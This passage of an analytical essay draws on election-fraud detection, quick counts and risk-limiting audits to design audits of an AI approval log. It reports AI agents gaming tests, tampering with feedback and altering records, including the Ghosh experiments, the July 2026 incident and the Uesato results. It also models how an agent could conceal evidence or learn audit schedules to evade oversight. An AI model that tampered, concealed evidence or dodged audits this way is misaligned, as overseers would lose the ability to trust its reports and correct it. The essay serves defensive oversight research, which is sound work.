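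The false alarm about late votes had serious consequences. Morales agreed to a new election on the day the OAS released its preliminary findings. Hours later he resigned under pressure from the military, and then fled to Mexico. Within a week, security forces under the interim government had killed twenty of his supporters. His party's candidate won the new election in 2020 with 55.1% of the vote.

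The dispute continued in July 2026, when Carlos Goitia, a member of Bolivia's electoral tribunal, began trying to recover 233 million bolivianos in public money spent on the annulled election. Erbol's *Vocal del TSE emprende gestiones para recuperar daño económico por el “fraude”* (2026) reports that he wants legal action against those responsible for the computer manipulation that the OAS alleged. He relies on the earlier audit and adds no new evidence about the votes.

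### How a quick count works

In a quick count, observers choose polling stations at random, wait for officials to count the votes there, copy the results and send them in, without asking anyone how they voted. The organisers add up the results, giving each part of the country its proper weight, and compare the total with the official one.

The main error is that a sample may differ from the whole country by chance. If the observers choose *m* stations and a candidate's share varies between stations with a standard deviation of *s*, then

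standard error ≈ *s* / √*m*

If the standard deviation across polling stations is 15 points, a sample of 1,000 stations gives a standard error of about 0.5 points, so the estimate will usually be within one point of the true figure. Sampling more stations makes the estimate more accurate, but interviewing more voters in an exit poll doesn't correct the error caused by refusals.

This assumes that all the sampled stations report. If remote stations send their results late or not at all, a quick count can have the same error as a projection from early returns. A quick count also relies on the result each station reports. It can expose officials who change the totals later, but if someone has stuffed the ballot box, bribed voters or turned opponents away, the copied result will already reflect that.

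The people who collect the results may also have a motive to deceive. Hicken and Mebane point out that election monitors aren't always impartial, and that losers can gain from alleging fraud just as winners can from denying it. So a copy of the results is much more convincing if its holder could not easily have forged it.

### Venezuela in 2024

Venezuela's electoral council declared President Nicolás Maduro the winner of the 28 July 2024 election. Its second announcement, which covered 96.87% of the tally sheets, gave him 6,408,844 votes (51.95%) and Edmundo González 5,326,104 (43.18%), according to MOE's *Review of tally sheets and electoral documents Venezuela 2024* (2024). The council published no results for individual polling stations.

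Venezuela's voting machines made it possible to check these totals. After the polls close, each of about 30,000 machines prints a tally sheet, and the law entitles the parties' witnesses to copies. Global Voices' *Venezuela everything you need to know about the precious tally sheets* (2024) explains that every sheet carries a unique code, a QR code and signatures. Opposition witnesses collected sheets from more than 80% of the machines, and González's campaign posted scans online. The sheets showed him winning with 67% of the vote.

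AP decoded the QR codes on almost 24,000 of the scans, from 79% of the machines. It counted 10.26 million votes, with 6.89 million for González and 3.13 million for Maduro. The official total was 12.34 million, which leaves about 2.1 million votes on other sheets. If Maduro had won all of them, he would have had 5.2 million. Adding all the votes from the 3% of sheets missing from the official count would bring him to about 5.6 million, still well short of González. Unlike in the other cases, sampling error and reluctant voters can't explain the gap, so the official result is impossible if the sheets are genuine.

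The government called the opposition's records false, blamed its own failure to publish detailed results on an attack on the electoral council's website, and opened an investigation, CBS News reports. Kronick, who analysed the published data, considers some initial scepticism about the records understandable. They came from a campaign with an obvious interest in the outcome.

Maduro's party had copies too. Jennie Lincoln, who led an observer mission from the Carter Center, an American organisation that monitors elections, told diplomats that the party had the same information from its own witnesses. The government could have exposed forged sheets by publishing conflicting ones or by releasing the result from each machine. Caracas Chronicles' *More Evidence Backs the Election Results Published by the Venezuelan Opposition* (2024) compared the scans with videos of results from polling stations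 and found many matches. A few figures differed slightly, often because of human error.

Quick counts pointed to the same result. A civil society project called AltaVista estimated the national vote from tally sheets at a sample of voting centres. In a check reprinted by The San Juan Daily Star, the New York Times broadly replicated the project's estimates to within two percentage points and concluded that the tallies were incompatible with a victory for Maduro. A document published by Diario Las Américas lists further counts, along with an exit poll by the firm Meganálisis:

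| Source | González | Maduro | González's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick count, sample of 1,000 machines | 67.4% | 30.0% | 37.3 points |
| Quick count, sample of 1,500 machines | 67.0% | 30.5% | 36.6 points |
| Tally sheets decoded by AP | 67.2% | 30.5% | 36.6 points |
| Meganálisis exit poll | 65.4% | 13.9% | 51.5 points |

González also won in the exit poll, but his lead was about 15 points larger than in the tally sheets. Maduro's supporters may have been less willing to answer, or afraid or embarrassed to answer truthfully. The quick counts came within one point of the much larger collection of sheets, although only 58% and 72% of their samples had reported, according to the results table. This agreement suggests that the sheets online were not selected from González's strongholds, but it isn't independent proof that they are genuine, because the quick counts probably used copies from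 many of the same witnesses.

The Carter Center said it could not verify the official result and called the missing station results "a serious breach of electoral principles" (*Carter Center Statement on Venezuela Election*). Its final report in February 2025 referred to the "apparent falsification of data", according to bne IntelliNews (*Carter Center's final report backs claims of opposition win in Venezuelan disputed*, 2025). The evidence that the announced totals were false is very strong.

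American intelligence files released in 2026 add little. They describe plans to manipulate Venezuela's electronic voting, but the CIA could not confirm that anyone had successfully carried out large-scale fraud (Diario Las Américas, *Archivos desclasificados de la CIA reavivan dudas sobre Smartmatic y elecciones*). The files draw on reports from 2004 to 2020 (Runrun.es, *¿Qué dice la CIA sobre las capacidades del chavismo de manipular elecciones*, 2026), so they are not evidence about the 2024 vote.

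### Why the cases give no false positive rate

| Alarm | Independent estimate | Official result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States 2004, exit poll | Kerry ahead by 3 points | Bush ahead by 2.5 points | Probably a false alarm |
| Georgia 2024, exit polls | Georgian Dream at 41%, 42% or 56% | Georgian Dream at 54% | Unresolved |
| Bolivia 2019, late votes | Morales ahead by 7.9 points in the early count | Morales ahead by 10.6 points | False alarm |
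| Bolivia 2019, other alleged manipulation | None; auditors examined forms and computers | Morales ahead by 10.6 points | Irregularities supported; effect on the outcome unresolved |
| Venezuela 2024, tally sheets | González at 67% | Maduro at 52% | Supported |

About half of the alarms in this table were false, but the share among all such alarms may differ, because these elections are well known only because people disputed them. Calculating a false positive rate would also require data on the clean elections in which the estimate matched the result and nobody complained.

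A list of disputed elections will contain a larger share of fraudulent elections than elections in general. Hicken and Mebane cite data on African elections from 1989 to 2007, in which all the main losing parties accepted the result in 93% of the elections rated free and fair, but in only 2% of those with irregularities serious enough to affect the outcome. The clean elections on the list will tend to be those with an unusually large polling error or a dramatic late shift, which makes the estimates look less reliable than they are.

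The exit polls from the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 are a small sample, but the elections were not chosen for having disputed results. An alarm set to go off when the average gap between poll and count within precincts exceeded three points would have gone off in two of the five. If all five counts were sound, that is a false positive rate of 40%, though five elections are far too few to measure the rate well. A company with an approval log could measure its false positive rate much better by recording every weekly comparison, including the uneventful ones.

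### Forecasts and copies of an approval log

Like an exit poll, a forecast of approval relies on a substitute for the recorded decision, and both can be wrong in the same direction on thousands of items. Exit polls have the advantage that their respondents have just voted, whereas a forecaster has to predict other people's decisions.

The equivalent of a quick count is a protected copy of the raters' decisions. When a rater presses approve or reject, the rating page could send a second message to a separate system that the AI can't reach. If the company copied a random 1,000 of the week's 10,000 decisions, the approval rate in the copies would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. Copying 2,500 would reduce it to 0.8, and copying all of them would remove it. Adding items does not reduce a forecast's systematic error.

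The copies need the same precautions as tally sheets. The company has to select them unpredictably, as with the protected judgments, and investigate any that go missing, since a system that could block copies might block the revealing ones. Each copy should also leave the rater's computer before the original reaches any machine the AI might control. Otherwise, the copy could repeat a value that has already been changed, as a quick count repeats the result from a stuffed ballot box. Copies also can't expose an assistant that has misled its raters.

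Early approval figures, like early election returns, can differ from the final result. Raters may take longer over difficult answers, which they reject more often. If approval is 74% for the first 6,000 judgments of the week and 64% for the last 4,000, the weekly rate is 70%. Someone who expected the early rate to hold would see a fall of four points and might suspect that something was deleting approvals.

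Venezuela's electoral council announced national totals but never the results from each machine, so nobody could find out which figures had changed. A company that keeps only a weekly approval rate would have the same problem. If it keeps every row, it can compare each copied decision with the recorded one and investigate any row where the two differ.

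## Auditing the record, and what audits deter

An alarm gives the company a reason to audit the log by comparing recorded approvals with what the raters decided. The company can check whether a logged value is the one the rater entered, or it can have someone judge the answer again to see whether a rater would approve of it now.

### Checking the record and judging again

A record check needs a protected original, such as the copy that the rating page sends to a separate system. Raters' tastes and forecast errors don't affect whether a logged value matches its original, so nearly every row will match if the channel is working properly.

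Callen and Long (2015), in *Institutional Corruption and Election Fraud*, used this kind of check on Afghanistan's 2010 parliamentary election. Staff posted a results form outside each polling station and sent a copy to an office that added up the votes. Callen and Long's team photographed the posted forms the next morning and compared them with the official figures about a month later. Because the two should have been identical, the comparison required no poll or theory of what honest results look like. The posted and official figures differed at 78% of the 346 stations for which the team had both.

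AI developers can do the same with scores. *Kepler* (2026) describes a system that plays the games in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark for AI agents. An agent might have influenced the score file, so the system's developers recount the agent's actions from a ledger that allows additions but no changes. They check that no level's score is based on fewer actions than the ledger shows, and look for signs that an agent edited the ledger.

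Having answers judged again is much noisier. Suppose a second rater disagrees with the first on 20% of answers, equally often in each direction. If the company has 149 answers judged again, it will find about 30 disagreements even if every row is correct. It therefore has to compare average approval between the original and repeat judgments, and would need about 5,400 repeat judgments to detect a two-percentage-point shift 95% of the time with a 5% false positive rate. If raters have become stricter in the meantime, the comparison will also be biased.

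A repeat judgment is still necessary if the assistant misled the rater, because the log and the protected original will then agree.

| What happened | Record check | Repeat judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Something changed the stored value | Finds it | Finds it only as a shift in the average |
| Some judgments never reached the log | Finds it if auditors start from the originals | Finds it if auditors sample all the answers that raters saw |
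| The rating page changed the value before making the copy | Misses it | Can find it |
| The assistant misled the rater | Misses it | Can find it if the new rater has better information |
| Raters' standards changed | Correctly finds nothing | May mistake it for corruption |

The company should start with record checks, because a mismatch has few possible explanations. If the records match and the gap remains, it can use repeat judgments to look for misled raters.

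### How many records to check

If something has altered a share *e* of the records, and the company checks *n* of them at random, then

probability of missing every altered record = (1 − *e*)*ⁿ*

Suppose true approval is 62% but the log shows 64%. Each altered row changes the number of approvals by one, so a two-point shift needs at least 200 altered rows out of 10,000, or 2%. If 149 rows are checked at random, the probability of missing every altered row is 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 5%.

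| Share of records altered | Checks for a 95% chance of finding one | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 2% | 149 | 228 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |

These figures allow auditors to draw the same row twice. If they don't, they need slightly fewer checks.

The gap test does far worse, even with much more data. With 10,000 forecasts, a total standard error of 1.57 points and a 5% false positive rate, it would detect a two-point shift in only about 36% of weeks. With the alarm set at three standard errors, it would detect the shift in 4% of weeks. The record check does better because forecast error doesn't affect it.

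Auditing also finds changes that cancel out. In the earlier example with 300 false changes in each direction, the average gap is zero, but 6% of the rows are wrong. A random sample of 49 rows would include at least one wrong row 95% of the time.

If the company suspects only inflated approval, it can restrict the audit to rows that record an approval. The 200 false approvals make up 3.1% of the 6,400 recorded ones, so 95 checks are enough. The restricted audit saves about a third of the work but can't reveal approvals that were recorded as rejections.

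A clean audit is also evidence against tampering. In an earlier example, an alarm had a 14% chance of being right. If any real tampering had altered at least 2% of the rows, 149 checks without a mismatch would reduce that chance to 0.8%.

A mismatch proves that the record is wrong, but not that an AI system changed it. If a software bug altered one row in 1,000, 149 checks would find at least one altered row 14% of the time. After the first mismatch, the company should check more rows, see whether the errors favour approval, and find out who or what had access to the mismatched rows.

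All these calculations assume that a check always detects an altered row. If it detects one only with probability *d*, the chance of missing every alteration rises to (1 − *de*)*ⁿ*. Asking raters to confirm the logged value is a poor check for this reason. If they noticed only 9% of alterations, the rate in Wu's experiment, 149 checks would expose tampering with 2% of rows only about 24% of the time.

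### Risk-limiting audits

Finding a few wrong records doesn't show whether they matter. Election officials face this problem whenever a recount turns up a misread ballot. Statisticians developed the risk-limiting audit for it, which Lindeman and Stark (2012) explain in *A Gentle Introduction to Risk-Limiting Audits*. Auditors examine randomly chosen paper ballots until they have strong evidence that the reported winner really won. If they never get it, they count every ballot by hand, and the hand count replaces the reported result.

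The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will stop short of a full count when the reported winner lost. With a limit of 10%, the audit has at least a 90% chance of correcting a wrong outcome, whether the cause is a bug, a misprinted form or fraud. A risk-limiting audit assumes that the outcome is wrong until the evidence suggests it is right, so weak evidence leads to more checking, whereas the gap test starts by assuming that the channel is sound.

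The simplest version needs only the ballots and the name of the reported winner. If the winner reportedly received 60% of the valid votes, the audit can work as follows:

1. Set *T* to 1 and draw a ballot at random.
2. Multiply *T* by 1.18 if the vote is for the winner, or by 0.82 if it is for anyone else.
3. If *T* exceeds 9.9, stop and accept the result. If it falls below 0.011, count every ballot by hand. Otherwise, draw another.

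This resembles the sceptic's bets on forecasts. In a tied election, half of the valid votes are for the reported winner, so the average multiplier is (1.18 + 0.82)/2 = 1 and *T* does not tend to grow. Fourteen votes in a row for the reported winner would end the audit. On average, the audit takes about 120 ballots if the reported winner's true share is 60%, but 3,860 if it is 52%. The number of ballots cast hardly affects how many must be checked. Lindeman and Stark calculate that about 97 ballots could have confirmed Barack Obama's 2008 victory in California, where 13.7 million people voted.

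A comparison audit is usually more efficient. Auditors compare each sampled ballot with the voting system's reading of it, as in a record check. Suppose 10,000 people voted, and the system gave the winner 4,000 votes and the runner-up 3,500. The margin is 5% of the ballots, and the audit can stop after 96 ballots if all of them match. If the system misread one ballot in a way that added a vote to the margin, the auditors need to check another 28 ballots.

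In November 2011, officials in Merced County, California, audited the city of Merced's mayoral election this way. The margin was 192 of 7,120 ballots. The auditors checked 198 ballots, all of which matched, and confirmed the winner at a 10% risk limit.

Just as an election audit checks the winner, an audit of an approval log can check a decision the company bases on the log. Suppose the company will release a new assistant only if true approval is above 60%, and the log shows 64%. The decision to release would be wrong only if at least 400 of the 10,000 rows (4%) were false approvals. The company can bet that the share is 1% instead of 4%. It starts with *T* = 1, multiplies *T* by 0.99/0.96 for each correct row it checks and by 0.01/0.04 for each false approval, and stops when *T* reaches 10.

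If 4% or more of the rows are false approvals, *T* has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 10. The audit ends after 75 rows if it finds no false approvals, and each one it finds adds about 46 rows. If *T* stays low, the company checks the whole log and recalculates approval from the originals.

If the company has digital originals for all 10,000 rows, software can compare every row, so the audit doesn't need a sample. Sampling saves work when the originals cover only some rows, or when a person has to inspect each row, for example by watching a recording of the rater's screen.

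### What the log would need

Lindeman and Stark warn that a risk-limiting audit "might be mere theater" unless officials can show that nobody has altered, added or lost any ballots. They recommend a separate check of how officials stored and guarded the ballots. For an approval log, the company would have to show that the AI system could not have accessed the protected originals.

Digital signatures can help reveal changes to a record. A signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and it no longer matches if anyone changes the signed data. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested AI coding agents while a program outside their reach signed a record of every action. In a scripted demonstration, he deleted four entries from a signed record and updated the accompanying list of files to match, but the record still failed verification. This protection depends on keeping the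 key away from the agent, and Ghosh acknowledges that outsiders have only his word that he kept it away.

The company also needs an independent list of how many judgments each rater made. Without it, an auditor who samples only the logged rows can't tell that some are missing. Election auditors use a similar list of how many ballots are in each box.

Finally, the log must be frozen before anyone chooses which rows to check. In Merced, the auditors first published the readings of all the ballots, so anyone could verify that the readings didn't change during the audit. The four people present then each contributed two digits to a starting number, which a program used to generate the list of ballots to examine. The list was unpredictable, but anyone could reproduce it by rerunning the program.

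### Why some audits must be random

If the company audits only after an alarm, it will learn how often alarms are right but not how much tampering the test misses. In the earlier example of 10,000 weeks, the test raised 575 alarms, of which 80 were genuine. Auditing those 575 weeks would reveal the 80 genuine cases but not the 20 tampered weeks without an alarm, so the company could not calculate that its test detects 80% of tampered weeks.

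The tampering that the comparison misses may also differ from the tampering it finds. For example, if the forecaster learned from inflated records, the comparison may not trigger an audit, but random checks can still find the tampering.

Research on election monitoring faces the same difficulty. *Improving electoral integrity with information and communications technology* describes mixed evidence on whether observers improve elections, and suggests this is partly because observers often don't choose polling centres at random, which makes their effect hard to measure.

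Checking 149 random rows every week would take 7,748 checks a year, fewer than the number of judgments the company collects in a week. A smaller audit would still find persistent tampering. If something alters 2% of the rows every week, 30 checks a week have a 45% chance of finding it in the first week and a 95% chance within five weeks. The company can check extra rows after an alarm, but it should keep those results separate when it estimates how common corruption is.

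### When rare audits deter

An AI system that knows about audits might respond by stopping its tampering or by putting more effort into concealing it. Gans and Holden (2026), in *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, study this choice with an economic model.

According to a standard argument about crime, a violation isn't worth committing if the expected penalty exceeds the gain, so a large penalty can make up for rare inspections. This has limits with people, who can't pay fines larger than their wealth. An AI system's developer writes the training objective, so it can make the penalty as large as it likes. But it can impose the penalty only if it finds evidence, which the system may be able to alter.

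Suppose a violation gains the agent *g* compared with behaving as authorised. The agent can spend *k* on concealment, which reduces the probability that an audit detects the violation to *q*. If the penalty is *F*, then deterrence requires

audit probability ≥ (*g* − *k*) / (*q* × *F*)

for every method of concealment available to the agent. The method with the largest value on the right determines how often audits are needed.

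For example, suppose the agent gains 1 from a violation and the penalty is 100. If the agent hides nothing and an audit has a 90% chance of detecting the violation, auditing 1.1% of cases is enough to deter it. If the agent can reduce that chance to 10% at a cost of 0.2, the company must audit 8%. Raising the penalty to 1,000 reduces this to 0.8%. But if the agent can erase all the evidence at a cost of 0.5, it keeps a gain of 0.5 and risks nothing, so no penalty or audit rate can deter it.

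Gans and Holden conclude that rare audits can deter every type of agent under three conditions:

- The evidence survives attempts to conceal it.
- The agent can't find out in advance whether an audit will take place.
- The penalty can exceed the loss of the reward for the task.

The second condition matters because an agent that knows when audits will happen can misbehave the rest of the time. Suppose it must give up *r* to learn the schedule. If the audit probability is *a*, it expects to gain (1 − *a*)*g* − *r* by violating only when no audit is coming. To remove this gain, *a* must be at least 1 − *r*/*g*. If *r* is 30% of *g*, the company has to audit at least 70% of cases, however large the penalty. Rare audits with severe penalties are therefore the most vulnerable to an agent that can learn the schedule. A company can avoid the problem by choosing which rows to audit after the log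 is fixed, as in Merced, because there is then no schedule to discover.

Stronger audits can also make audit results harder to interpret. In the model, they deter some agents, but those that keep breaking the rules spend more on concealment. The share of violators that the company catches can fall as it audits more, and the harm these violators do to others can rise. A drop in detected cases might mean less tampering or better concealment.

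### The July 2026 incident in this model

Gans and Holden apply these conditions to the attack on Hugging Face. The first condition held because the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter the records, but the other two did not hold.

The agents expected the scorer to disqualify them if it caught them cheating. But most of the tasks they discussed on their message board were ones that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and only a correct answer earned credit. If disqualified, they could lose only the credit for the task, which they had little hope of earning honestly. Stopping also earned no credit, so cheating was never worse than stopping. Agents that believed they were already disqualified had no reason to fear disqualification.

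The scorer was also fixed before the agents began, so learning how it worked could help them avoid detection. Gans and Holden suggest that giving agents credit for stopping when a task has no authorised solution would reduce what they gain from a violation. A comparable step for an approval log would be to score an assistant higher for declining an impossible request than for giving a bad answer.

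This explanation assumes that agents weigh penalties and probabilities much as they do in the model. Gans and Holden accept that a stated penalty may not change how an AI system ranks its options. A system that learns from experience also has to encounter the penalty to be deterred by it, which would rarely happen if only 1% of cases were audited. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), another mathematical model of the incident, leaves out such learning but notes that agents that watched others attack for days without consequences would probably come to expect less risk. Deterrence would then fade unless the company sometimes visibly caught an attacker. According to the same model, removing agents' access to systems they don't need works whatever they believe about detection.

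Uesato and colleagues penalised an agent for suspected tampering, using a detector that was easy to evade. The agent tampered in 84% of episodes, compared with 78% for agents without the penalty. The difference is too small to show that the penalty increased tampering, but the penalty clearly did not deter it. Uesato and colleagues suggest combining a detector with a training method that doesn't reward undetected tampering, or using the detector only to decide whether to release a system. The second use is still risky if the agent has learned to evade the detector during training.

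### Announced monitoring in elections

Field experiments provide better evidence that announcing an audit can change behaviour, although the subjects were people. In Afghanistan, Callen and Long selected 471 polling centres. On election day, they sent letters to the managers of 238 randomly chosen centres, saying that researchers would photograph the results forms and compare them with the official figures. The researchers visited all 471 centres, but the managers who got no letter didn't know they would.

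Theft or damage of election materials by candidates' representatives fell from 18.9% to 8.1%. Votes for the most powerful candidates fell from about 21 to about 15 per polling station. Because the researchers chose the centres at random, differences between the centres are unlikely to explain these results.

The direct measure of fraud was less conclusive because most of the forms were missing. The team could photograph only 20% of the forms at centres that had received letters and 15% at the others. Callen and Long estimate that the letters prevented between 9 and 17 changes to the vote total of a typical candidate with ties to provincial election officials. The lower estimate could be due to chance. The missing forms could also hide fraud, since anyone planning to change the results had a reason to remove the forms.

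Monitoring one place can move fraud to another. In *Deterring or Displacing Electoral Irregularities?*, Ichino and Schündeln studied voter registration before Ghana's 2008 election. Officials had expected about 800,000 new voters but registered nearly 2 million. Some people had registered again by mistake after losing their cards, but the main parties also accused each other of bringing in supporters to register illegally.

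The researchers first chose at random which constituencies would have observers, and then which areas within them the observers would visit. They needed both steps to measure displacement. Suppose two neighbouring areas would each register 100 extra people. An observer in one area turns away 20, and 10 of them register next door. The areas then have 80 and 110 extra registrations, a difference of 30, but the observer has reduced the total by only 10. Comparing the total with that of a similar constituency without observers gives the correct figure of 10.

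In constituencies with observers, the number of registrations grew about one-sixth less in the areas they visited than in the others. Some of the difference came from people registering nearby instead, but registrations also grew less overall in constituencies with observers, so the observers both deterred and displaced irregularities. *Electoral fraud or violence* reports a similar pattern in Ghana's 2012 election. Observers reduced fraud at the polling stations they watched, but in areas dominated by one party, activists moved it to stations without observers.

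Displacement did not appear in Afghanistan. If another centre within a kilometre had received a letter, votes for powerful candidates fell by about another seven. One possible reason for the difference is that Ghana's party agents could see where the observers were and drive supporters elsewhere, while Afghan managers had no list of the monitored centres. An approval audit should therefore cover every rater and type of answer. Even then, a system that can no longer alter the log might do more to mislead raters, which checking the record can't detect.

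### Do AI agents respond to a warning?

Ghosh tested warnings on AI agents. He gave them programming tasks with a deliberately wrong test, so they could pass only by cheating. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 such tasks. Ghosh then repeated the tasks with one sentence added to the instructions.

| Added sentence | Tasks on which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| None | 22 of 60 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 of 60 |
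| A person will review the work | 6 of 60 |
| The session is recorded | 6 of 60 |
| Do not write special cases to pass the tests | 1 of 60 |

The warnings about monitoring clearly helped, but the plain instruction that didn't mention monitoring worked best. The agent may have cheated less because the warnings reminded it of what people wanted, not because it feared detection. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), which also tested AI agents on small programming tasks, cheating agents almost always recognised the conflict in their written reasoning, but only a third considered whether someone would catch them.

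Ghosh also tested for displacement by telling the agent that it had a second, private workspace that nobody would record or review. In fact, he recorded it in the same way. The agent cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, compared with 6 when it had only the recorded workspace, and never used the private one to write a cheat. The test was large enough to rule out a full return to the original rate of cheating, but had only a 41% chance of detecting an increase half that size.

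These results come from one model on short tasks, with no training on the outcomes. An agent that repeatedly earned reward for cheating might learn to ignore the warnings.

The experiment also supports checking a complete record instead of the final result. In three runs, the agent changed a test and then restored it. The final files looked untouched, but the protected record showed the changes.

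### Removing the gain from tampering

If an AI system can easily erase the evidence, one remaining option is to make tampering pointless. Decoupled approval tries to do this by separating the action that might affect the feedback from the action being evaluated.

In ordinary training, the agent takes an action and receives feedback on it. If the action also tampers with the feedback, the agent learns to repeat it. In decoupled approval, the agent draws two actions independently from the same probability distribution, takes one, and asks the supervisor about the other. The feedback changes only the probability of the action the agent asked about.

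Suppose an agent chooses equally often between an honest action, which deserves a score of 1, and a tampering action, which deserves 0 but adds 5 to whatever feedback arrives. In ordinary training, the honest action scores 1 and the tampering action scores 5, so the agent learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, the agent tampers half the time, whichever action it asks about. This adds an average of 2.5 points to both scores, bringing the honest action to 3.5 and the tampering action to 2.5. The honest action therefore keeps its one-point lead.

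Uesato and colleagues prove this more generally for policy gradients, a common training method that adjusts an agent's settings in proportion to the feedback. Let *δ*(*k*) be the true approval of the queried action *k*, *c* the offset added by tampering, and *v*(*k*) the change in settings that makes *k* more likely. The average update is proportional to

E[(*δ*(*k*) + *c*) × *v*(*k*)] = E[*δ*(*k*) × *v*(*k*)] + E[*c*] × E[*v*(*k*)]

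where E stands for the average. The second term splits into a product because the offset depends on the action taken, which is independent of *k*. The average of *v*(*k*) is zero, since the probabilities of all the actions must still add up to 1. That leaves the same average update as training with no corruption at all.

Decoupling also reduced tampering in a simulated world of apples and blocks. An agent trained on approval with policy gradients tampered in 18% of episodes without decoupling and 6% with it, the same rate as an agent trained directly on true rewards. With Q-learning, another training method, decoupling reduced the rate from 26% to 12%. But standard agents tampered in 78% of episodes, so much of the improvement was already there without decoupling. The approval-trained agents considered only the immediate score for each action, so they had no reason to create opportunities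 to tamper later. The approval was also given by a program that had learned from the true rewards, rather than by people.

The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the feedback on every action. This can't be exactly true in an approve-or-reject log, because an approval is already the highest value the log can record. But a weaker condition is enough. If tampering turns a fraction *f* of rejections into approvals regardless of which answer the rater is judging, the average recorded value becomes *f* + (1 − *f*)*δ*(*k*). The constant *f* drops out as before, and the factor 1 − *f* only slows learning, so the average update still points in the right direction.

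The assumption fails if tampering favours particular answers. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an action that raises the feedback only for queries about that action. An assistant that altered the log only for its own overconfident answers would still learn to give more of them. Decoupling would also require raters to judge answers that the assistant never gave to a customer, without seeing how they would have turned out. It does not discourage tampering that happens for other reasons, so the company would still need to check the records.

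## Keeping forecasters honest when an audit may follow

Comparing recorded with predicted approval works only if forecasters report what they expect raters to decide. A paid forecaster, or an AI model whose training rewards good forecasts, may report something else if that earns more money or reward. The company must therefore choose carefully what it scores forecasts against and how forecasts affect its decisions.

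### Scoring against the log

A common measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.6 scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16 if the outcome is an approval and 0.6² = 0.36 if it is a rejection. If a forecaster believes that the chance of approval is *b* but reports *r*, the expected score is

*b*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *b*)*r*² = *b*(1 − *b*) + (*r* − *b*)²

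The first term on the right doesn't depend on the report, and the second is zero only if *r* = *b*. A forecaster who wants a good score should therefore report *b*. Scoring rules with this property are called proper.

A proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for honestly reporting their beliefs about whatever the company uses as the outcome. Suppose true approval is 60%, tampering would raise the recorded figure to 70%, and the forecaster thinks tampering has probability *q*. If the company scores forecasts against the recorded figure, the best report is 60 + 10*q* percent.

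| Chance of tampering | Best forecast | Gap in a tampered week | Gap in a clean week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.1% | +9.9 points | −0.1 points |
| 20% | 62% | +8 points | −2 points |
| 50% | 65% | +5 points | −5 points |
| 90% | 69% | +1 point | −9 points |

Rare tampering barely affects the forecast. But once the forecaster expects tampering in more than about 53% of weeks, the gap in a tampered week falls below the 4.7-point alarm threshold used in earlier examples.

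A better-informed forecaster makes the test worse. One that could tell which weeks involved tampering would forecast the recorded 70% approval for those weeks and 60% for the others, so the gap between forecast and recorded approval would always be zero. Scoring forecasts against the log would reward the forecaster for detecting tampering but not for reporting it.

### Scoring against audited decisions

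The company can avoid this by scoring forecasts against the raters' own decisions, taken from protected originals. The forecaster then does best by reporting 60%, however likely tampering is. The company doesn't need an original for every row, because if it chooses rows at random after the forecaster has committed to its forecasts, the expected score on those rows equals the average score over the whole log.

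The reward for honesty is small, however. If every answer has a 60% chance of approval, a forecaster that always says 65% scores only 0.0025 worse per answer, on average, than an honest one. That difference would exceed two standard errors only after about 1,500 audited rows, which is more than ten weeks of auditing at 149 rows a week, the sample size in an earlier example.

### When the forecast decides whether to audit

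Keeping forecasters honest is harder if a large gap between predicted and recorded approval triggers an audit, because the forecaster can then influence whether one takes place. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) describes a mayor who will hold a ceremony in a park, or rent a banquet hall if rain is likely. A weather forecaster related to the hall's owner has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain.

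A forecaster of approval may similarly want to avoid an audit. A human forecaster might have to defend the forecast to annoyed colleagues, and an AI forecaster might lose reward if its developers treat every alarm as a mistake. Suppose an audit costs the forecaster *c*, measured on the same scale as its average Brier score for the week. Shading every forecast by *d*, meaning moving it that far from the forecaster's real belief, costs *d*². If shading is certain to prevent the audit, it is worthwhile as long as

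*d*² < *c*, or *d* < √*c*

A penalty of 0.01 for being audited therefore makes up to 10 percentage points of shading worthwhile. That penalty is about 4% of the 0.24 that an honest forecaster would expect to score if every answer had a 60% chance of approval. The first few points of shading do the least harm to the forecaster's expected score. Shading by 5.3 points, which reduces a ten-point gap to 4.7 points, worsens it by 0.0028.

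This calculation assumes that the company scores the forecasts whether or not it holds an audit. If it learns the raters' real decisions only through audits, shading that prevents an audit carries no penalty, because nobody scores the shaded forecasts.

A forecaster that gains from finding tampering has the opposite incentive. Suppose it earns a bonus of 1 whenever an audit confirms tampering, which occurs in 1% of weeks. If it lowered its forecasts enough to trigger an audit every week, it could earn up to 0.01 a week on average. Lowering them by up to 10 points would again be worthwhile, and almost all the extra audits would find nothing.

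Boutilier's remedy is to pay the forecaster a proper score plus whatever the decision costs it. If an audit costs the forecaster 0.01, the company pays it an extra 0.01 whenever its forecast leads to an audit, so shading no longer helps. The company has to know the cost to do this exactly. If the real cost is 0.012, the uncompensated 0.002 still makes up to 4.5 points of shading worthwhile.

A company that doesn't know how much a forecaster loses from an audit can give accuracy more weight instead. If it multiplies the score by 100, shading a forecast by *d* lowers the score by 100*d*², so a forecaster that would lose 0.01 from an audit has reason to shade by at most one percentage point.

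### Random audits and weighted scores

Even a forecaster with no outside interest may want to influence a decision if she is scored only on the option chosen. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company that will invest in solar or wind power, whichever looks more likely to make a profit. The current forecasts are 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. An expert agrees with the forecast for wind but thinks the chance for solar is 1/3. The company pays her only for improving the forecast of the option it chooses.

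If she is honest, the company invests in wind and she earns nothing, because she has not improved the wind forecast. If she claims that wind has no chance of making a profit, the company invests in solar, which is the worse investment, and she can expect to earn 2/9 for correcting the solar forecast.

The same could happen with approval forecasts if the company pays only for audited weeks, and only for improvements over a simple prediction such as last month's average. A forecaster would then benefit most from audits in the weeks it can predict best, and could exaggerate its forecasts to get them.

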